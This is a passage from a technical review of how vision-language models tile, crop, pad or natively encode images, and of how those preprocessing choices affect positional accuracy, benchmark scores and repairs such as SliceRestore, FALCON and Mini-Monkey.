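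*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) presents similar maps for later models: LLaVA-NeXT in two sizes, Molmo and Qwen2-VL. Each picture shows one shape on a plain background, in one of 81 cells. The 5,832 pictures cover every combination of the 81 cells, four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface. The paper doesn't discuss cropping, but all its pictures are square, so a centre crop would have removed nothing.

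The larger LLaVA-NeXT model (13 billion parameters) had very different accuracy maps for two questions about the same pictures. When asked about the shape, it scored lowest in the top corners, at 83% and 90%, and reached 100% in almost every cell of the lower part. When asked whether the surface was matte or glossy, it reached 81% near the centre but fell to 45% towards the corners, which is no better than guessing. The preprocessing was identical for both questions, so a fault that destroyed pixels in one region would have shown up in both maps. A milder loss of detail, however, could reduce accuracy on the harder question without affecting the easier one.

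Rizzoli and colleagues interpret the shape results as a tendency to attend to the last image tokens. They suggest that the projector's training data may be responsible, because both sizes of LLaVA-NeXT showed the same pattern. Molmo did not, and recognised shapes almost perfectly in every cell except the top right.

These maps also give evidence about the effect of seams, though Rizzoli and colleagues did not design them for that. In a 672-pixel square image, LLaVA-NeXT's seams run through the middle of the fifth row and the fifth column of the grid. Yet the model named nearly all shapes correctly in the lower part of the image, which the vertical seam crosses, and judged surfaces best near the point where the seams meet. A simple shape is apparently easy to recognise from its two halves and an overview image.

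CIVET nearly supplies the control that EntityGrid-QA lacks. Rizzoli and colleagues also asked where the object was, with nine possible answers from "top left" to "bottom right". They scored the answers by F1, which combines how often a label is correct when the model gives it with the share of true cases the model finds. Qwen2-VL, which encodes the image without tiling it, averaged an F1 of 70 for the four corner regions and 45 for the other five, which would be classed as lying on seams in EntityGrid-QA. It scored only 15 for "center left" and 19 for "center right". An untiled model can thus produce what looks like a seam effect, at least when the question is about location.

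Much of this probably comes from the location words, since even human annotators agreed with the grid's labels only 73% of the time. They used "center" for a narrower column than Rizzoli and colleagues had drawn. EntityGrid-QA asks different location questions, and two of its three question types don't ask about location, so its seam effect may well be real. But the published accuracies average over all three types. A separate accuracy for naming the object would be much stronger evidence.

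### A preference for the centre in CLIP

Many of these models use CLIP as their vision encoder, so a weakness in CLIP could affect all of them. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 versions of CLIP and related encoders without a language model. They first used photographs from the What'sUp dataset, in which one object is on, under, or to the left or right of a table or chair. The encoder had to choose among four captions, and the right one named both objects. They counted the "on" photographs as centred and the others as off-centre. Every encoder was less accurate on the off-centre photographs, by 17 to 56 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the better ones, scored 94.2% on the centred photographs and 76.7% on the off-centre ones.

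An object under a table differs from one on top of it in more than position, so Chew and colleagues also built GRID, a dataset that holds object size fixed. They took small pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles from standard collections and placed them on textured backgrounds, either in the middle cell of a seven-by-seven grid or in a random cell of its outer ring. The accuracy gap shrank to between 2 and 5 points for the four versions in their main comparison. On average, accuracy was 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% in the outer ring.

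Most of the difference in the photographs may therefore come from something other than position. That conclusion is tentative, because the objects behind these averages were only one patch wide and the encoders mostly failed to recognise them anywhere, so recognition rates could not differ much between positions. Chew and colleagues report that a difference between positions remained with larger objects.

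The researchers ruled out centre cropping. Their software applied CLIP's usual centre crop, but this left the GRID pictures unchanged because they were already 224-pixel squares. For What'sUp, the researchers looked at every photograph after preprocessing and confirmed that the objects were still visible. This check is weaker than the one on GRID, because an object can lose a part and still be visible.

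Chew and colleagues propose that the cause lies at the end of the encoder, where CLIP summarises a picture in a single vector. In many versions, this vector comes from an extra token that attends to all the patches. In their examples, this token attended mainly to the middle of the picture, while the patch tokens still carried information about objects near the border. They conclude that the encoder captures this information but loses it in the summary.

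Chew and colleagues tested this by stopping the summary token from attending to itself in the last layer, so that it had to rely more on the patches. On What'sUp, average off-centre accuracy rose by 8.9 points across four versions of CLIP. Accuracy for centred objects also rose by about 4.6 points, so the gap narrowed only from 36 to 32 points. On GRID, accuracy rose slightly in both places and the gap stayed at about 3.4 points. The change improved the encoders in general but did little to reduce their preference for the centre, which weakens the case that the summary token is the main cause. SigLIP also showed a gap, of 27.5 points on What'sUp, and Chew and colleagues say the bias is not limited to encoders with a summary token.

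It is also unclear how much this affects multimodal models. LLaVA-style models pass the patch tokens to the language model, and by this account those tokens still represent an object near the border. CIVET offers some support for this. CLIP alone scored 14% at locating a shape, barely better than guessing, while the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which use a CLIP encoder, scored 42% and 47%. The patch tokens evidently hold location information that CLIP's summary vector does not make usable, although the language model's training could also explain part of the improvement.

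In a tiled model, any preference for the centre would apply to each tile separately. The corner positions in EntityGrid-QA are fairly close to the middle of a tile, while the seam positions are at the tiles' borders. Part of the seam effect could therefore come from the model neglecting tile borders rather than from the cut itself. Testing an object right next to a seam but not across it would help separate the two causes.

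### Telling a centre crop from a preference for the centre

An encoder that is less accurate near the border can produce an accuracy map that looks just like that of a centre crop. The simplest way to distinguish them is to test square images, because a centre crop removes nothing from them, while the encoder's bias remains. Another test is to rotate a wide image by 90 degrees. A crop's weak regions then move from the left and right to the top and bottom, whereas an encoder bias should reduce accuracy along all four sides in both orientations. Enlarging an object near the border makes it easier to recognise if the encoder is the cause, but has no effect while the whole object stays within the strip that a crop removes.

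The most decisive test is to replace the object. Suppose the experimenter swaps a red cup near the left edge of a wide photograph for a blue one. If the crop removes that part, the encoder receives the same pixels both times, and a model that always picks its most likely next word must give the same answer. If the encoder receives the cup but gives it little weight, the word probabilities will shift even if the answer stays the same. This test works on a single photograph and needs no accuracy map. With a commercial system, the experimenter has to repeat each request several times because answers can vary even when the input doesn't.

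### Small changes to ordinary pictures

Since late 2025, several groups have moved or resized ordinary test images by small amounts. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted whole images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, moving the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. On NaturalBench, a set of short questions about photographs, at least one of these shifts changed the answer for 11% of the images with LLaVA-1.5, 17% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 24% with the 3-billion version. In a smaller test of two commercial models, the rates were 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each individual shift changed between 4 and 8% of the answers.

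These numbers count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so they are not error rates. They also don't isolate a single cause. In Qwen2.5-VL, which has no tiles, a shift both moves the picture relative to the patch boundaries and carries a thin strip to the opposite side. LLaVA-1.5's answers changed least among the open models, which may be because of its low resolution. A 16-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to about 5 pixels before it reaches the encoder.

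In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the thresholds where a tiny change in image size makes the software choose a different arrangement of tiles or tokens. In one example, a one-pixel difference in height took MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four tiles to two, and its answer changed from the correct "24" to "1". Among pairs of images that differed by one pixel, they compared those that fell on opposite sides of a threshold with those that stayed on the same side. Across seven models and four benchmarks, crossing a threshold switched answers between right and wrong more often, by 5.6 percentage points on average. The average is 4.9 points without the two InternVL models, which had far fewer image pairs than the others, only 22 in one benchmark.

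A one-pixel resize alters the pixels as well as the arrangement, so Lin and colleagues also kept the image fixed and imposed the other arrangement on it. In all four model families they tested this way, changing the arrangement switched more answers than changing the image did, by 3.6 to 7.9 points. This is good evidence that preprocessing choices affect answers even when the picture stays the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of seams, because a new arrangement can change the number of tokens, the scale and the seams at once, and Qwen models have no seams.

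They collected 300 errors that appeared under one arrangement and disappeared under another for the same image. In 59% of them, the model could still read out the needed text from the same image tokens when the prompt told it what to read. The text had survived the preprocessing and the encoder, but the model had not used it to answer the original question. An error that depends on the tiling therefore doesn't prove that the tiling destroyed information. In the other 41%, the text may have been lost, or the prompts may have failed to elicit it.

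In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) placed unaltered images on a larger white canvas, either in the middle or in the top left-hand corner. They used 1,000 questions from five benchmarks and tested models that included LLaVA-1.5, Llama-3.2, Pixtral and several versions of Qwen. The models consistently did worse when the image was in the corner. In a model that doesn't resize its input, an image in that corner keeps its original alignment with the patch grid, so shifted patch boundaries can't explain the worse performance. They attribute it to a learned preference for centred content.

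Two other explanations remain. Raster order begins at the top left, so without a test in the bottom right, the experiment cannot separate a preference for the centre from an effect of token order. For LLaVA-1.5, cropping could also explain the result. If a 4:3 picture is placed on a canvas twice its width and height, a centre crop removes an eighth of the canvas's width from each side. This cuts off a quarter of the picture's width if the picture is in a corner, and none of it if the picture is in the middle. Whether this happened depends on which of the two LLaVA-1.5 releases the experiment used, the one that crops or the one that pads. Cropping could not explain the results for the models that take images whole.

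### How often ordinary images are affected

These experiments use a blank canvas, which keeps them controlled but makes them a poor guide to everyday use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures are simple and lack complex backgrounds. Real surroundings can make an object easier to identify, as a saucer does for a half-visible cup, but they can also make it harder. When Zhang and colleagues scattered nine other numbers around the one they asked about, Qwen-VL-Chat's score on the smallest print fell by 10 points. EntityGrid-QA also puts five of its nine object positions on a seam, a far larger share than most photographs would have.

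Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) give a more realistic figure in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*. They found that splitting an image two by two without overlap cuts through 9 to 19% of the target objects in architectural drawings, floor plans, photographs and artificial images. They sent the pieces to the model in separate requests, but the geometry is the same as for tiles inside a model.

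If a seam cuts 9 to 19% of the relevant objects, and accuracy on those objects drops by the 6 to 9 points found in EntityGrid-QA, average accuracy falls very roughly by half a point to just under two points. The two figures come from different models and different objects, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. An effect this small may help explain why the problem rarely shows up in ordinary benchmarks, because the sampling error with 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points.

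The effect on documents may be much worse than this estimate implies. Any line of text wider than a tile must cross a seam, and a misread digit matters more than a seam through a picture of a bear. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the extra instability at the thresholds was 7.3 points for questions about scanned documents, against 3.8 for general questions about photographs. Tests with a single word on a blank canvas can't show how often a seam crosses the number a reader needs. Measuring the effect of seams on documents would require taking real pages and questions, marking where the answer is on each page, and shifting only the seams.

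## Training comparisons and repairs

Finished models that split images into tiles usually also differ from those that don't in their encoders, language models and training data. Researchers can better isolate the effect of tiling by training one design twice and changing only how it encodes images. They can also try to repair a tiled model by letting its encoder combine information from different tiles. This should reduce errors if they arise because the encoder couldn't do so before.

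### One model trained with and without tiles

In *LLaVA-UHD v3*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly compared tiling with native-resolution encoding. They used the same data to train two versions of a model that combines the SigLIP2 encoder with Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Both versions accepted images of up to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels, but one cut each image into as many as nine tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, while the other encoded it at native resolution.

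| Test | With tiles | Native resolution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | 67.5% | 69.6% | 2.1 points |
| Spatial probes | 62.6% | 73.6% | 11.0 points |

ShapeGrid, the set of spatial probes, consists of about 4,000 artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with questions about the shapes' number and their relative distances, positions and areas. Sun and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so chance could account for some of the 2.1-point difference on the general benchmarks. The gap on ShapeGrid is much too large for the choice of test pictures to explain.

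The seams between tiles don't cut through the shapes in these pictures, so such cuts can't explain the 11 points. Sun and colleagues built each picture from 336-pixel squares with one shape in each, and arranged the squares in layouts that match the tile grids, such as two by two or two by three. They did this to separate spatial perception from the damage that cutting does to objects. Under the LLaVA-UHD rule, which the tiled version follows, a picture of 1,008 by 672 pixels fills exactly six square tiles, one for each shape.

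The loss must therefore have another cause. Encoding tiles separately can cause errors in two ways even when no object is split between tiles. First, the encoder can't compare shapes in different tiles, which matters for questions about area and distance. Second, it uses the same position embeddings for every tile, so a star in the middle of the top-left tile produces the same encoder output as a star in the middle of the bottom-right tile. The language model has to tell them apart using the order of the tiles and any markers between them. With native-resolution encoding, the position embeddings cover the whole picture.

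### The cross-shaped loss

To examine location more closely, Sun and colleagues made 8,000 pictures that they call Sudoku. Each is a three-by-three grid with a red five-pointed star in the centre and other shapes or objects, such as a bear, a car or a plane, in the eight cells around it. The model must say in which direction a given object lies from the star. The cells come from the same pool of 336-pixel squares, so the full picture is 1,008 pixels on each side and each cell should again fill one tile.

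The native-resolution version was about equally accurate in all eight directions. The tiled version was less accurate when the object was directly above, below, left or right of the star, so a map of its accuracy shows a cross of lower values.

A lack of exchange between tiles doesn't explain the cross by itself. The encoder keeps the star's tile separate from all eight tiles around it, so accuracy should fall as much in the corners as in the other four. The cross may arise because the tiled version locates objects only roughly. Suppose it mistakes a cell for the one next to it 5% of the time at each dividing line. An object in the left column can be misplaced only to the right, but an object in the middle column can be misplaced to either side. The model then gets a corner right 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of the time, and the cell directly above the star 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%, of the time. Any uncertainty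 about location would produce a cross, though it would also lower accuracy somewhat in the corners.

This could also explain why Qwen2-VL, which has no tiles, did better in the corner regions than elsewhere in the CIVET maps. A cross therefore doesn't prove that tiling is the cause. The evidence for tiling in this experiment is that the native-resolution version showed no cross on the same questions.

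Sun and colleagues also measured attention from the words of the answer to the correct cell. This attention was weaker in the tiled version than in the native-resolution version for the four cells of the cross, and about the same for the corners. They take this as evidence of how tiling causes the errors. But a model with an uncertain estimate of an object's location would also spread its attention more widely, so the weaker attention could be an effect of the problem rather than its cause.

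### How well matched the versions were

The two versions had the same training data but did not always receive the same pixels. Training began with 4.3 million captioned pictures, about 300,000 of them pictures of text. The native-resolution version received these pictures at their original size, while the tiled version received only a 336-pixel thumbnail of each. The tiled version first received tiles in the second stage, which had 858,000 examples.

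The native-resolution encoder thus had far more training on detailed pictures, which may explain part of its lead on the general benchmarks. This should matter less for the large, simple shapes in ShapeGrid. However, the tiled version also had less chance to learn how tiles fit together, which could well matter on ShapeGrid. Using tiles in both stages would have made the comparison fairer.

Tiling may have changed the order of the tokens as well as their encoding. If the tiled version kept each tile's tokens together, as LLaVA-UHD does, some of the loss could arise in the language model. The comparison is good evidence that tiling as a whole makes locations harder to judge, but it doesn't show which part of tiling is responsible.

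### Qwen2.5-VL and MiniCPM-o 2.6

Sun and colleagues then tested two released models on the Sudoku pictures: Qwen2.5-VL, which uses native-resolution encoding, and MiniCPM-o 2.6, which uses tiles. This time they asked for the row and column of an object that could be anywhere in the grid. Qwen2.5-VL was accurate in every cell, but MiniCPM-o 2.6 was much less accurate at the top and on the right. The two models have almost the same average on OpenCompass, a collection of general benchmarks (70.9 and 70.2), so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the result.

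One pair of models is too little evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that even training on large amounts of data can't overcome the limits of tiling. The two models differ in their training and encoders as well as in tiling, and probably also in how far they compress the image. MiniCPM-V 2.6, a close relative of the tiled model, reduces its image tokens sixteenfold, compared with fourfold in Qwen2-VL, and stronger compression can blur an object's location. Weakness at the top and right is also a different pattern from a cross. The question changed along with the models, so we can't tell which change altered the pattern.

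Qwen2.5-VL processes images at native resolution, but its encoder still separates patches for most of the encoding, much as tiling does. To save computation, most of its layers restrict attention to small windows, and only four let every patch attend to the whole image. The model nevertheless located objects well throughout the grid, so a few layers of global attention may be enough for locating objects if the position information covers the whole image.

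### Letting tiles exchange information

The SliceRestore adapter, which Huang and colleagues built for their model HiRes-LLaVA, adds such an exchange to a tiled encoder. It works in four late layers, the 19th to the 22nd:

1. It joins the features of all tiles into one large map, in their original arrangement.
2. It processes this map in two ways. A small filter mixes each patch with its eight neighbours, including those across a seam. Separately, the adapter shrinks the map, applies attention across the whole of it and enlarges the result.
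3. It adds the two results together, cuts the map back into tiles and adds each piece to the output of that tile's ordinary attention.

The filter alone moves information one patch per layer, so over four layers it reaches 56 pixels across a seam if the patches are 14 pixels wide. The attention path reaches the entire picture, but with less detail. Both start only after each half of a cut object has passed through 18 layers separately.

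On EntityGrid-QA, HiRes-LLaVA scored 62.0% when objects were on a seam and 66.5% when they were inside a tile. LLaVA-NeXT did about as well inside a tile but nearly 4 points worse on a seam. A successful repair should produce this pattern, with a gain at the seams and little change elsewhere. But the remaining 4.5-point gap doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' description of their model's accuracy as consistent across all positions.

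It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the adapter. HiRes-LLaVA differs from LLaVA-NeXT in its training data and in how it compresses image tokens, and Huang and colleagues did not run it on EntityGrid-QA without the adapter. They did remove the adapter for four benchmarks of text, charts and documents:

| Version | TextVQA | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
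| No adapter | 60.0 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| With adapter | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 38.4 | 53.6 |
| With adapter and separator tokens | 61.8 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 41.4 | 55.4 |

The adapter's gain of 0.7 points can't come from extra pixels or image tokens, because the adapter doesn't add either. But the gain is small, and accuracy fell slightly on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, where repairing seams should help.

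The separator tokens helped more, by 1.8 points. These learned tokens mark for the language model where the overview image, each tile, and each row of tiles ends. Because they don't rejoin an object split between tiles or let the encoder compare tiles, their effect suggests that some errors in tiled models occur because the language model misinterprets the layout, which would also fit the losses on ShapeGrid. The compression method mattered more than either change. Replacing a common method based on learned queries with Huang and colleagues' own raised the average from 46.0 to 52.9.

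*FALCON* (Zhang, Shao et al., 2025) lets tiles exchange information in every layer of the encoder. It adds 64 learned vectors, called registers, to each tile. The registers use attention to gather information from the patches in their own tile. In each layer, an additional attention step then lets the registers of all tiles attend to one another. In the next layer, the patches can attend to their own tile's registers, which now carry information from other tiles.

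This takes much less computation than joining all the patches. A picture with 16 tiles has 9,216 patches but only 1,024 registers, so attention compares about 1 million pairs instead of about 85 million. The model passes only the registers to the language model, so it also uses a ninth as many image tokens.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. One, from the document-reading model TextMonkey, lets patches attend across seams within local windows. The other, from Mini-Monkey, uses a second grid of tiles, as described below. The V* benchmark tests perception of small details in large images, MME-RealWorld covers large photographs and diagrams, and POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there.

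| Method | V* | MME-RealWorld, perception | MME-RealWorld, reasoning | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 51.3 | 38.2 | 35.6 | 85.7 |
| Second grid of tiles | 50.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 86.3 |
| Attention in local windows | 60.2 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 86.4 |
| Attention between registers | 61.3 | 42.1 | 39.0 | 87.3 |

On V*, attention between registers raised the score by 10 points, and attention in local windows raised it by nearly as much. Neither method adds pixels or image tokens. If the gain comes from sharing information between tiles, most of it seems to require sharing only between nearby regions.

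However, both methods also add attention layers that can learn during the last stage of training, when the rest of FALCON's encoder is frozen. The version without exchange has no such layers, so it can't adapt its encoder at that stage. The SliceRestore comparison has the same weakness. A simple control would add the same layers but let them attend only within each tile. If accuracy rose as much, the gain would be due to the extra training capacity rather than the exchange.

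None of FALCON's benchmarks compares objects on a seam with objects inside a tile. In examples from Zhang, Shao and colleagues, the registers' attention continues smoothly between tiles with the exchange but breaks off without it. These examples confirm that information crosses the seams, but they don't show that this corrects the mistakes seams cause.

### Cutting the picture more than once

*Mini-Monkey* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the encoder unchanged and cuts the image into tiles twice, along different lines, so that an object split by one grid may be whole in the other. The model receives a fine grid of 10 to 24 tiles, a coarser grid of 3 to 8 tiles and an overview image.

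For a photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the published rule gives a fine grid of five columns by three rows and a coarser grid of four by two. The vertical seams lie at pixel columns 384, 768, 1,152 and 1,536 in the fine grid and at 480, 960 and 1,440 in the coarser one. In the fine grid, the seam at 768 cuts an object that spans pixel columns 700 to 900, but no vertical seam crosses it in the coarser grid. Both grids cut an object that spans pixel columns 300 to 500, the fine grid at 384 and the coarser one at 480.

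The rule is meant to keep the two grids' seams apart, but it doesn't always. It requires only that the numbers of columns and rows in the fine grid not be multiples of those in the coarser grid. Some seams still coincide when the two column counts, or the two row counts, share a factor greater than one. For an image twice as wide as it is high, the rule selects grids of six by three and four by two. Six is not a multiple of four, but both are even, so both grids have a seam down the middle of the image.

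Huang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on InternVL2-2B, a small tiled model. OCRBench, which measures text reading, has a maximum score of 1,000.

| Version | TextVQA | OCRBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tiles | 73.4 | 784 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary tiles, with further training | 73.3 | 787 | 85.3 |
| Ordinary tiles, 32 in number | 74.3 | 782 | 85.9 |
| Overlapping tiles | 70.6 | 758 | 83.5 |
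| Second grid, no further training | 75.2 | 800 | 86.7 |
| Second grid, with further training | 76.0 | 806 | 88.0 |

These controls are better than most. Neither further training without the second grid nor raising the number of ordinary tiles to 32 made much difference, so extra training and extra image tokens don't explain the improvement. The method also raised OCRBench scores by 15 to 23 points in all five models that Huang, Liu and colleagues tried it on.

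However, the second grid also shows every object at a second size, which could help even if no seam cut anything. Another method that combines several image sizes scored 74.8 on TextVQA, above ordinary tiles, but only 776 on OCRBench. The experiments lack a control with a second grid of the same size whose seams coincide with those of the fine grid. Comparing this control with the shifted version would isolate the effect of moving the seams.

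The gains also don't follow the pattern expected from seams. InternVL2-2B improved by 2.6 points on TextVQA, which consists of photographs containing text, but by only 0.5 points on DocVQA, where more lines of text should cross a seam. Under a stricter scoring method, the gains were 2.6 and 1.7 points. Smaller models didn't clearly benefit more either, although Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that cuts harm them most. On TextVQA, the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 gained 1.8 points, the 2-billion version 2.6 and the 8-billion version 1.9. In FALCON's tests, the second grid lowered the score on V* by a point.

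Overlapping tiles made every score worse in the Mini-Monkey comparison, although they seem a simpler solution because a small object on a seam can appear whole in at least one tile. Huang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the duplicated content leads the model to describe things that aren't in the image, and the lower POPE score is consistent with this. But they describe no retraining for the overlapping version, so the scores may have dropped because the model wasn't trained on tiles that repeat part of the picture.

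Molmo, an open model, also overlaps its tiles but avoids the duplicates. Its encoder processes the shared strip in both tiles, so patches near a seam can attend to neighbours on both sides, but the language model receives only one copy of each part of the picture. The result in Mini-Monkey therefore isn't evidence against overlap in general. Overlap takes up some of the encoder's input, though, so the same number of tiles shows the picture at a slightly lower resolution.

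*INF-LLaVA* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of cut objects in another way. Besides ordinary tiles, it uses small copies of the whole picture, made by taking pixels at regular intervals. For a 672 by 672 pixel image, one copy takes every second pixel in every second row, starting at the top left. Three more copies start one pixel to the right, one pixel down, or both. Each copy is 336 pixels wide and shows every object whole at half its size, and the four copies together contain every pixel of the original.

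After encoding, the model returns the tile and copy features to their original positions and combines the two sets with attention. It then averages neighbouring features to reduce the number of tokens. The encoder processes twice as many images as with ordinary tiles. Skipping pixels also harms fine detail, since a vertical line one pixel wide appears in only two of the four copies.

The published results for INF-LLaVA provide little evidence about seams. Ma and colleagues evaluate the model on general benchmarks, such as ScienceQA and MMBench, and do not compare its accuracy on objects that a seam cuts with its accuracy on other objects. They also show examples in which it answers correctly with an image of 1,008 pixels but not with one of 336 pixels. In one, it has to find the team with 16 points on a scoreboard. These examples show the value of resolution, which ordinary tiles also provide.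 A comparison with LLaVA-1.5 uses the same training data, but INF-LLaVA has a newer language model and receives larger images.

### Counting errors from cut objects

Benchmark averages don't show how many wrong answers involve a cut object. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted such cases by hand in *MRD*, though for a different kind of system, one that divides a large image into small crops, selects those that seem relevant to the question and gives only these to the model. On V*, the researchers attributed errors in 10.7% of all test cases to an object divided between crops. These cases made up about two thirds of the errors, and some had a second cause, such as a misleading background.

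This share is probably higher than it would be for tiles inside a model, because a system that selects crops can discard half of an object, while a tiled model still receives both halves and usually an overview image. Nobody seems to have made the same count for ordinary tiles, although it would only require marking the tile boundaries on a few hundred images that the model answered wrongly.

### What native-resolution encoding costs

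If separating the tiles causes errors, the most direct remedy is to encode the image whole, but this takes more computation. Sun and colleagues measured the time before a model produces its first word, which includes encoding the image and processing its tokens in the language model. They combined the same language model with each of three native-resolution encoders, including MoonViT, which comes from the model Kimi-VL, and their own ViT-UHD.

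| Encoder | 512 × 512 pixels | 768 × 768 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoonViT | 61 ms | 146 ms | 296 ms |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | 84 ms | 138 ms | 225 ms |
| ViT-UHD | 55 ms | 76 ms | 121 ms |

The largest size has four times as many pixels as the smallest, and MoonViT takes almost five times as long to process it. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder takes less than three times as long because most of its layers compare patches only within small windows. Larger sizes don't always improve accuracy. MoonViT averaged 66.3% on six general benchmarks at the smallest size, 67.1% at the middle size and 66.9% at the largest.

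Tiling is still faster than processing the whole image at once with an ordinary encoder. For a 1,344 by 1,344 pixel image, the percentages Sun and colleagues report imply about 170 ms for MiniCPM-V 2.6, which uses tiles, and about 300 ms for Qwen2-VL, which does not. Their own model, LLaVA-UHD v3, took 154 ms without tiles.

ViT-UHD saves time by merging each square of four neighbouring patches into one at several points inside the encoder, so later layers compare fewer patches. Merging can make text harder to read. In one test, simple averaging lowered the score for text and charts from 61.8 to 53.4. A version with smaller initial patches and learned merging weights reached 64.6, though it also had an extra stage of training. When Sun and colleagues gave MoonViT and ViT-UHD the same extra training, their average scores were nearly equal, but ViT-UHD scored about a point lower on TextVQA.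 Even with merging, computation grows quadratically with the number of patches, and Sun and colleagues still expect long delays for images larger than about 4,000 pixels across.

### Which open models use tiles

In November 2025, Sun and colleagues described a growing trend towards native-resolution encoding in models such as Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, MiMo-VL and Kimi-VL. Several of these researchers had earlier helped build the original LLaVA-UHD, which uses tiles, so their own work followed the same trend. They note that modules for exchanging information between tiles, such as SliceRestore, had found little use in industry, and suggest that a lack of large-scale training is one reason.

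Some models still used tiles by then. Sun and colleagues list InternVL3.5, from August 2025, among them, and the 2026 experiments by Lin and colleagues included MiniCPM-V-4.5, which also uses them. Tiled models can read documents well. On DocVQA, InternVL2 scored 91.6% and MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored 90.8%, compared with 94.5% for Qwen2-VL.

These examples don't show which leading open models still use tiles in late 2026. A developer can change the encoder between releases, so a model's name is not a reliable guide to how it processes images. The preprocessing code for the exact release shows whether it cuts images into tiles, and the encoder's code shows whether it restricts attention to windows.

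## Released software and commercial systems

The code released with a model doesn't always determine what the encoder receives, because another program can run the same weights with its own preprocessing. Most users never look at this step. If it crops the sides off a wide image, the model still loads and gives answers that look sensible, and users get no warning.

### LLaVA-1.5 with and without padding

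The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, is available in two releases. Its developers publish the original for use with their own code, and an entry in its settings makes it pad images. Hugging Face distributes a converted copy that crops them instead. This copy is for Transformers, a library that many researchers use to run open models. The two releases gave enhaoz different answers. With the 1,920 by 1,080 photograph from earlier, the object in columns 100 to 300 reaches the encoder in the original release but is cropped out in the converted copy.

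A reply in another Hugging Face thread, *convert llava-v1.5-7b to liuhaotian/llava-v1.5-7b-hf format*, confirmed the difference. A user had fine-tuned the original model and wanted to convert it to run with vLLM, a program for serving models quickly. The reply recommended a conversion script but also advised comparing the two versions' outputs, because the original pads images and the Transformers processor "doesn't yet". A developer who missed this advice could train a model on padded photographs and then run it on cropped ones, and would not see the problem in the training results.

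The mismatch probably arose because LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder. An early edition of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists CLIP's image processor, which normally crops images, as the component that prepares LLaVA's input. The original model pads images instead, which the page doesn't mention.

Hugging Face later added an image processor for LLaVA that can do either. In the code from Hugging Face (2024), the processor works in this order:

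1. If the option `do_pad` is on, it adds equal margins to the two ends of the shorter side, in the average colour of CLIP's training images.
2. It resizes the image so that the shorter side has the required length.
3. If `do_center_crop` is on, it cuts out the central square. This removes nothing from an image that is already square.

By default, `do_pad` is off and `do_center_crop` is on, so the processor still crops images unless the user changes the settings. According to the current *LLaVA* documentation page, users should set `do_pad=True` to match the original model's outputs. This note appears near the end of the usage instructions, and the example code above it omits the option, as does the example code on the model's Hugging Face page, *llava 1.5 7b hf*. In August 2026, that page showed 2,867,462 downloads in a month. The figure includes automated and repeated downloads, so it isn't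 a count of users, but the version that crops by default is clearly in wide use.

The example code can also mislead readers who do know about padding. Its `padding=True` setting adds filler tokens to the text so that questions of different lengths can go through the model together, but it does nothing to the image. The safest check is to process a wide picture with a red stripe at its left end and look for the stripe in the resulting pixels.

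The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, has its own code for preparing LLaVA's images. This code was reorganised by ngxson (2025) in *clip : refactor, add `image_manipulation` and `llava_uhd` classes*. Defaults can also change when a user updates a library. A question on the vLLM forum, *What means “using a slow image processor?*, quotes a Transformers warning that version 4.52 would switch to a faster image processor, even for models saved with the older one, with "minor differences in outputs". Someone repeating an experiment therefore needs to know which software and version prepared the images, as well as the model and its weights.

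### The effect on benchmark scores

Users have noticed lower scores with the converted copy, but nobody in these threads isolated the effect of cropping. The most detailed attempt used MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions whose perception part covers the existence, number and position of objects, among other things. In a Hugging Face thread, NaForAll reported a score of around 1,000, compared with more than 1,500 in the LLaVA-1.5 paper. The posted script omitted the "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels used in training, which may well explain most of the gap.

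A second user in the thread, using a standard evaluation toolkit, scored 1,482 on the perception part, compared with 1,510 for the original. A member of Hugging Face's LLaVA team pointed to the padding and suggested using the new LLaVA image processor instead of CLIP's. The user made the change and scored 1,482 again.

The user described changing only the name of the processor, and the new processor crops by default just as the old one did. The encoder therefore probably received the same pixels both times, in which case the identical score is not evidence that padding doesn't matter. The user then ran the converted model with the evaluation code from the authors' repository and scored 1,456. The two evaluation programs gave results 26 points apart for the same converted model, almost as much as the 28-point gap the user was trying to explain.

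The closest evidence for the hallucination benchmark POPE comes from Xu and colleagues, who retrained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 without padding. They adapted the encoder's position embeddings to each image's proportions and kept the maximum of 576 image tokens. They also tested the original and retrained models on images whose longer side they had doubled with blank padding.

| Benchmark | With padding | Without padding | With padding, longer side doubled | Without padding, longer side doubled |
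|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
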